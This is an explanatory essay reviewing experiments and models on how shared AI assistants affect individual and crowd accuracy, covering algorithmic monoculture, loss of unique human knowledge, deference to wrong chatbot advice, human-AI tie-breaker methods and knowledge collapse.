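Before AI assistants existed, researchers debated how convergence relates to accuracy, using experiments where people saw other people's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues concluded from their experiment with students in Zurich that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, because the students' estimates converged while the group's error fell only slightly.

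A few people made enormous guesses about the border, so the ordinary average of first guesses was 1,959 kilometres, far above both the true 734 and the median of 300. Lorenz and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which gives a typical guess of 338 for this question. But participants in one condition saw the ordinary average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slight improvement to this average, which was usually much too high and so pulled people up toward the truth when the typical guess was too low. Seeing a badly wrong average can therefore make a crowd more accurate if the crowd errs in the other direction.

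Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can improve a crowd's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats, and paid them for accuracy. Participants in groups of 40 answered once alone, then revised their answers twice. Before each revision in the 13 *decentralized* groups, everyone saw the average answer of four others. In the 13 *centralized* groups, one person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. A control group revised without seeing anyone's answers.

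| Decentralized groups, in standard deviations | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Error of the average | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Error of the median | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The average answer became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups, and individual error fell by 23%. If everyone had given other people's answers the same weight, individual answers would have moved closer to the group's original average, but the average itself would not have changed. But people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less, so they had more influence on the final average. In the centralized groups, the average was as likely to get worse as to improve, depending on whether the central person's answer drew the others toward the truth.

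The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the spread fell a lot and the crowd's error fell a little, but only Becker and colleagues found clear evidence that the error fell. Using simulations based on earlier data, they argue that Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect this. They also cite two re-analyses of the Lorenz data. One found that individuals had become more accurate, which follows from the identity when variance falls and the crowd's error doesn't rise. The other found that people closer to the truth had revised less, which is also what helped the decentralized groups.

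The group average still improves less reliably than individual judgments do. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals became more accurate but the group average did not, though the effect on the average may have been too weak to detect.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how people's first estimates are distributed, as well as on how centralized the network is. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds, but the re-analysis found that centralization alone isn't enough to predict the result. The model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) leads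 to a similar conclusion, that influence can help or hurt depending on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with.

### A shared assistant at the centre

A shared assistant resembles the central person in a centralized group, since everyone hears from it. If people move a share *w* of the distance toward its answer, so does their average:

new error of the average = (1 − *w*) × old error + *w* × assistant's error

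The crowd's average improves only if the assistant's answer is on the same side of it as the truth, and not too far past the truth. When the ten people move halfway to the assistant's answer, their average gets closer to the true figure of 734 kilometres if that answer is between 700 and 836. The average of their individual squared errors falls over a far wider range, from 0 to about 1,560 kilometres. The first range is narrow because this crowd's average was already only 34 kilometres off, and it would be wider for a crowd whose average was less accurate.

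An assistant is only partly comparable to a central person. Becker and colleagues chose their central person at random, so on average she knew no more than the others, whereas an assistant often has more information than its users. She could also correct herself after seeing the others' average, but an assistant normally has no access to other users' views. It is also unclear whether people who are right resist an assistant's influence as much as they resist that of strangers. Only experiments that measure crowd accuracy with AI advice can settle this.

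### Two firms, one ranking

Sharing an algorithm can also cause harm when people choose among options instead of averaging estimates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two firms can make worse hires by using the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own evaluator. They call this shared use *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of growing one crop everywhere. Earlier warnings mostly concerned rare shocks, such as a recession that makes every lender's credit model fail at once, but the harm they identify can occur without a shock.

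In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the identical ranking. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining name on its list. The theorem requires two conditions:

1. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second.
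2. The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, there is an algorithm that each firm would prefer to use regardless of what the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if they used their own evaluators.

In a small example of their model, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. Each evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

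| Average value of the person hired | Both use evaluators | Both use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that hires first | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Firm that hires second | 52.7 | 50.0 |
| Total | 124.1 | 123.6 |

The algorithm helps the firm that hires first. The other firm gets the second candidate on the same list, but its own evaluator might have noticed that the best candidate was still available. Neither firm gains if it alone goes back to its own evaluator, so both keep using the algorithm.

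The loss here is small and occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm leaves the firms better off in total, as the better assistant did for the crowd of 100. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in another example with three candidates. They also construct cases in which hiring the wrong people costs more than those people produce, and the total falls from positive to negative. With three firms and four candidates, they found a case in which each firm's average result fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551.

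The result also depends on how errors arise in the rankings. The two conditions always hold in the kind of model used for the table. But in another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in a third, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It is not yet known how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

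Firms that use the same chatbot to rank applications only partly fit the model. Their managers may overrule the chatbot, and it may rank differently for each firm. Human evaluators are not fully independent either, because many favour applicants from the same schools and former employers. Replacing them with a chatbot therefore loses less independence than the model assumes.

### Votes, searches and tastes

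Groups usually settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, which raises the same problem, though the formulas differ. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%.

Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. When three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. Sasahara and colleagues point to experiments in which people often treated related signals as independent, so users may well trust such agreement too much.

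In a search where one success is enough, such as the search for a drug that works, each additional person with a different idea raises the chance that somebody succeeds. Averaging doesn't help because, as Becker notes, two poor solutions don't combine into a good one. If 100 people independently have a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one success is 87%. If an assistant instead gives them all the same idea, which has a 5% chance of working, each person's chance more than doubles, but the group's falls to 5%.

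Questions of taste or value have no true answer, so θ is undefined. Researchers can still measure how far people's views on a tax or their favourite stories have converged, but they can't use the identity to judge whether the group is better off. For that, they need another standard, such as whether readers want a choice of different stories or whether people still hold the views they would reach after hearing both sides.

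## Does convergence carry shared information or replace people's own analysis?

Convergence both carries shared information and replaces people's own analysis. People who consult an AI usually become more accurate on average, so some of the answers they converge on must be correct. But when the AI is wrong, many of them give up answers they would have got right on their own. How often they do this may depend on whether they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

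Suppose two doctors ask an assistant about a patient's rash, and both diagnose Lyme disease. One learned from the assistant that Lyme rashes often lack the familiar ring, looked at the rash again and decided that it fit the diagnosis. The other copied the assistant's answer. This difference would show only if the assistant had been wrong, or if the doctors had to diagnose the next patient without it.

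### Six tests

Researchers can create such situations on purpose. The table lists six tests and what each explanation predicts.

| Test | If people gain information | If the AI replaces their analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Make the advice right or wrong at random | They follow right advice much more often than wrong advice | They follow both about equally often |
| Look only at questions the AI gets wrong | They keep most of their own right answers | They lose most of them |
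| Compare individual and crowd accuracy | Both improve | Individuals may improve while the crowd gets worse |
| Give the same facts as plain text, without a verdict | The text produces about as much convergence | The finished answer produces much more |
| Combine people's answers with the AI's without contact | This does no better than giving advice | This does better, because advice suppresses what people know |
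| Take the assistant away | People stay more accurate than before | They fall back to where they started, or below it |

Accuracy is a weak test of whether convergence carries shared information or replaces people's own analysis. A rise in individual accuracy, such as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found, fits both explanations, because people who copy a good assistant also become more accurate. Crowd accuracy has a similar problem, since a crowd can do well by blindly copying an excellent assistant, or do badly despite reasoning carefully if everyone starts from the same misleading fact. Crowd accuracy is still a good test of whether convergence helps a group.

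Randomly making the advice right or wrong is the most informative of the six, because the questions are then equally hard in both cases. Outside such experiments, the questions an AI gets wrong tend to be harder for people too.

### What people know that the AI does not

The founding study, *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to examine *unique human knowledge*, meaning what people know that the AI doesn't. People who received AI advice gave more similar answers and became more accurate individually, but they lost unique human knowledge.

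The researchers then simulated groups from their experimental data. Groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it, even though their members were individually more accurate.

An invented example shows how convergence can do both. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the AI gets 80 right. Without the AI's advice, each person has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. With it, that chance rises to 90% on the questions the AI gets right and falls to 20% on those it gets wrong. On each question, people make errors independently of one another.

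| Right answers | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on the 80 questions the AI gets right | 48 | 72 |
| One person, on the 20 questions the AI gets wrong | 12 | 4 |
| One person, in total | 60 | 76 |
| Majority vote of 101 people | 98 | 80 |

The second row covers unique human knowledge. Each person loses 8 right answers on those 20 questions but gains 24 elsewhere, for a net gain of 16. The group loses much more on the same questions, because its majority goes from right on nearly all of them to wrong on nearly all of them.

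A loss of unique human knowledge doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. If a person in this example can't tell when she is right and the AI is wrong, she does best by always following the AI, which would give her 80 right answers instead of 60. But the group would then lose what she knew and the AI didn't.

People seem to be bad at judging which tasks they can do well themselves. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people and an image-recognition program sorted photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and either the person or the program could hand a photograph to the other. The pair outperformed the program alone when the program handed over the photographs it had low confidence in, but not when people chose what to hand over. People were willing to use the program, and they tried to follow a good rule for handing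 over photographs when the researchers taught them one, but they misjudged which photographs they could classify themselves.

Fügener and colleagues propose personalizing the advice to remedy the loss of unique knowledge, and they report that such interventions work well for both individuals and crowds. For example, an assistant might advise each person only on the kinds of question they usually get wrong. Different people would then get advice on different questions, and each would keep their own judgment where it is strongest. To do this, the assistant needs a record of each user's past answers and whether they were right. A hospital could perhaps assemble such a record, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't have one.

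The study predates ChatGPT. Newer models get fewer questions wrong, so people have less unique knowledge to contribute. But these models also answer more kinds of questions, and they answer in fluent prose, which may make their wrong answers harder to resist.

### Advice that is right or wrong by chance

Two sets of experiments published in 2026 tested how readily people follow chatbots that are wrong. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

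Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or a wrong one that sounded confident (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, about 46% of answers were right without the chatbot, 71% when the chatbot was right, and 31% when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed right advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after errors.

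Because the chatbot's errors were assigned at random, the fall from 46% to 31% directly measures the loss of unique human knowledge, about a third of the answers people would otherwise have got right. Unlike trivia questions, these problems contain everything a person needs to check the answer. For example, anyone who adds 10 cents to $1.10 gets $1.20 and can see that something is wrong. So this is good evidence that the chatbot replaced some people's analysis.

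The chatbot only partly replaced people's own analysis. If a random third of answers had been blind copies of the chatbot's, that would explain the drop in accuracy to 31%, but accuracy with right advice would then have been about 64%, and it was 71%. The higher figure suggests that people used some judgment, either because some recognized a right answer when they saw it or because those who consulted the chatbot were mostly the ones who would otherwise have been wrong.

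By these figures, access to a chatbot raises the average accuracy of even such uncritical users as long as it is right on more than about 38% of the problems, and a good chatbot would easily exceed that. People also make the same intuitive error without AI, so an assistant that is usually right could improve the group's collective answer as well as individual answers.

Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance *cognitive surrender*. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined whether people still admit ignorance, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the model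 they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

The table shows the results of the third of these experiments, which had 812 participants. When money was at stake, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
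| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

Without money at stake, nearly two thirds of the right answers were lost, a larger loss than in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Some of these were probably lucky guesses about a colour. Money made people consult the AI a little less (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and get more answers right, but hardly anyone went back to declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in a search engine, and the share who declined without money at stake fell from 35% to 1%.

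When people who don't know the answer abstain, they leave the group's decision to those who know something. If ten colleagues have seen a film and ninety have not, a vote on a question about it works well as long as the ninety abstain. With an assistant, the ninety all vote for its answer, which makes the group of informed voters look larger and more united than it is.

These results measure deference, not the usual accuracy of AI advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash some of the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. It isn't unreasonable for someone who has no idea about a turtle's colour to accept an answer from a usually reliable source, but being confident in that answer seems harder to defend.

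One of these experiments could also help measure the sharing effect. The researchers prepared three wrong responses to each question and showed one at random to each person who asked for advice. If the responses named different wrong answers, one could compare pairs of people who saw the same response with pairs who saw different ones.

### Forecasters with a good or a bad assistant

The most direct test of individual against crowd accuracy comes from Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a stock index, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Nobody could look up the answers, and neither could the AI. Each participant got one of three chatbots:

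- a good assistant, which ran on GPT-4-Turbo and had instructions to reason like a *superforecaster* (one of the small group of people who forecast exceptionally well)
- a bad assistant, which ran on the same model but had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before
- a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, which had instructions not to give forecasts and served as the control.

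People's average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. Their similar effect is surprising because the good assistant was more accurate on all six questions when the researchers asked both for forecasts directly. For Mediterranean arrivals, the good assistant's forecast was 20% too high and the bad one's was 471% too high.

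Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that even the bad assistant told people the rough size of the answer. They could type in any number, and many probably had no idea whether the answer was in the thousands or the millions. The bad assistant's forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, but that is still far better than a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment does not isolate the reason for the gain.

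The researchers used the median forecast to represent the crowd. They had predicted that the assistants would make crowds less accurate, because people who get similar advice make similar mistakes. The result depended almost entirely on the question about Bitcoin. Many participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with Bitcoin's price. The median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher among those with the bad assistant, which happened to bring it closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without that question.

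| Error, in standard deviations | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

On the five remaining questions, the bad assistant made individuals about 29% more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error. This would happen if it replaced extreme errors, which have little effect on a median, with a smaller error that everyone shared. The good assistant made individuals 41% more accurate and did not increase the crowd's error. Both assistants ran on the same model and presumably made people's forecasts more similar, so the quality of the advice would explain why only the bad assistant made the crowd less accurate.

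This reading is weakly supported because the researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data, and five questions are very few. It is also unclear from their description whether they calculated the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors. If they calculated the median of people's errors, the figures describe a typical forecaster instead of a crowd, and the bad assistant would have removed the worst forecasts while making the typical one worse. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude only that the assistants did not consistently harm crowd accuracy.

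Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot. The control group's model was weak and gave no forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that people with no AI might have done better than all three groups, but they think this unlikely. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and Spiro notes that AI systems improved steadily in Metaculus forecasting tournaments in 2024 and 2025, while remaining below the best human forecasters. A more accurate AI is also more likely to improve the crowd's forecasts, at least if people's remaining errors don't become much more alike.

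### Combining answers without contact

Another way to find out whether advice suppresses what people know is to keep people away from the AI and combine their answers with its answers afterward. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this with data from earlier experiments. Their method works as follows:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
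2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

A simulation tested this tie-breaker method on ten datasets from 2019 to 2024 with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths in the bowel, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

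It would be natural to conclude that the method wins by protecting unique human knowledge. The details point the other way.

| | Person with AI advice | Tie-breaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI is right (compared with people alone) | +5.5 points | +15.9 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI is wrong (compared with people alone) | −5.3 points | −17.2 points |
| After a disagreement, right AI answer accepted | 34% | 71% |
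| After a disagreement, wrong AI answer accepted | 20% | 53% |

When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker method led to worse final decisions than advice did. It still led to better decisions overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and an independent second person backed its right answers twice as often as people who had to change their own minds. People who saw the advice mostly kept their original judgments, so in these experiments advice neither replaced people's analysis nor conveyed much information.

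Berger and colleagues give two reasons why advice did so little. People rely on it too rarely, and they can't distinguish right advice from wrong advice well enough. To separate the two, they borrow a measure from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If d′ is 0, people accept right and wrong advice equally often.

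Applied to the averages in the table, the formula gives 0.43 for people who saw the advice. Someone with that score who had to choose between a right and a wrong piece of advice would pick the right one about 62% of the time, not much better than chance. The tie-breakers scored 0.48, so they separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones about as well, even though they had never seen those answers. On these averages, the tie-breakers' main advantage was that they had no earlier answer to defend.

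Shaw and Nave's participants accepted over 90% of right advice and about 80% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.44. They were about as bad at judging the advice as people in the other datasets, but far more willing to follow it. This may be because they could ask the chatbot before answering, whereas in several of the other datasets, including those on deepfakes and rearrest, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's. If the order explains the difference, assistants will replace more analysis in daily life than in experiments that ask for a first opinion, because most people turn to a chatbot before they have made up their minds. But the experiments also used different tasks and kinds of AI, so comparing their averages can only suggest that the order matters.

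The tie-breaker method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of its advantage may come simply from asking that extra person. It also depends on people being competent at the task. When people had to detect fake hotel reviews, they were right only 51% of the time, and some forms of AI advice with explanations outperformed the method.

Independent answers help most when people and AI make different mistakes. According to Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Zöller and colleagues combined doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases with those of five language models. Groups of models beat 85% of the doctors, but doctors often knew the answer when the models failed. Groups that included both did best. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes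 a similar result by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16 members.

Convergence would erode this benefit. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when people's decisions closely match one another's and the AI's, no combination of human and AI accuracy lets the tie-breaker method beat both the AI alone and a vote among three people. If the tie-breaker has privately asked the same chatbot, its answer is in effect counted twice. The same would happen more slowly if doctors who used one assistant for years came to judge cases as it does.

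### Facts without a verdict, and life without the assistant

If an assistant changes people's judgments by informing them, the facts alone should have much the same effect as a finished answer. There is little evidence on this, and most of it concerns opinions. In Walter's experiment on immigration, a written list of arguments changed people's views at least as much as a chatbot did. In another experiment, biased writing suggestions changed people's views more than prepared arguments did. Neither experiment used questions with correct answers, so they can't show whether people took in facts or just adopted a position.

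The data that Berger and colleagues re-analysed come closer to providing a proper test. In the study of fake hotel reviews, some people saw the AI's verdict, while others saw only the evidence behind it, such as highlighted words or similar reviews. One could check whether people who saw only the evidence agreed with one another as much as those who also saw the verdict. If they agreed much less, the verdict would account for most of the agreement among those who saw it.

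Explanations don't seem to help people tell right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues found no clear improvement across 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice. For skin-cancer specialists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice alone. But most of these explanations were highlights, examples and heat maps from fairly simple systems. A modern chatbot can lay out its reasoning in sentences and answer questions about it, which might make errors easier to spot or only more persuasive.

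The most natural way to test whether people learned anything is to take the assistant away, but evidence from such tests is still sparse. Berger and colleagues cite three early education studies that suggest AI harms learning because students come to depend on it. They also cite one study that found benefits from using AI intermittently, and another that found benefits when people first tried to solve the problem themselves, which fits the idea that the order matters. Five studies with different tasks can't establish how common either outcome is.

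Skill and variety also need to be measured separately, because students who lose practice may all get worse in different ways, and their answers would then spread out once the assistant was gone. There is little evidence on variety beyond the tentative signs in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. Even a firm finding would be ambiguous, because people will go on agreeing whether they have learned the same true fact or picked up the same habit. Telling these apart would require a record of accuracy before, during and after the period of use.

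### When fewer people find things out

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which relying on an assistant may harm everyone else even if the user loses nothing. In the model, a good decision requires both *general knowledge*, which belongs to a whole community, and *context-specific knowledge*, which concerns one person's situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the MIT research centre that published the paper, gives the example of an investor. She needs to know how stocks differ from government bonds, but also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money.

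The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. People also acquire them together. Someone who works out how to invest her own savings learns about her situation and adds a little to what the community knows, perhaps by explaining what she learned to a friend or correcting a mistake in a forum. Nobody pays her for this contribution, so she doesn't consider it when deciding how much effort to make.

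An AI agent that tells a person what to do with her savings gives her good advice, but it replaces her own effort, so she no longer makes her small contribution to general knowledge. If many people rely on agents this way, general knowledge declines. General knowledge makes it more worthwhile for people to investigate their own situations, so as it declines, they make even less effort. When effort responds strongly enough to these incentives and the agents' accuracy exceeds a threshold, the economy can tip into *knowledge collapse*, in which general knowledge eventually vanishes.

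A toy version of the model shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose that 20% of a community's general knowledge goes out of date each year. Without AI, people's own investigations add 50% of the existing stock each year, until the stock reaches some natural limit. If agents take over half of the investigating, people still add 25%, so the stock keeps growing. If agents take over 70%, people add only 15%, so the stock shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. The tipping point is at 60%, and just below it nothing seems to be wrong because the stock is still growing.

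In the model, making AI more accurate therefore helps only up to a point, beyond which people lose more in shared knowledge than they gain from better advice. The Stone Center concludes that if shared knowledge has already fallen too far, governments should impose a moratorium on AI agents until it recovers, then permanently cap the agents' accuracy. A less drastic remedy in the model is to improve how people share and pool what they find out, which always makes the community better off and collapse less likely.

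In this model, general knowledge can decline without people converging, because each person can get different, excellent advice for her own situation while nobody produces general knowledge. Personalized advice, which Fügener and colleagues propose as a remedy for simulated crowds, would not prevent this decline and might hasten it by making the assistant more useful. Their study concerns knowledge that people have but don't use, whereas this model concerns knowledge that people never acquire.

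The result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that it describes a real economy. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that each make one choice about effort, with no overlapping generations and no people who simply like finding things out. Robbins argues that including older people, the grandmothers of the title, would change the paper's main results about stability. The objection is reasonable because a minority of enthusiasts and teachers could preserve a body of knowledge after most people had stopped contributing. The model's general knowledge also comes from human effort. If AI agents contributed their own discoveries, collapse would be less likely, though people would then depend on the agents for general knowledge as well.

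*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion model in which many people learn from the same AI. It compares one global system that pools everyone's beliefs with several local ones, each trained on nearby people or a single topic. The local systems improve learning in every environment modeled. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.
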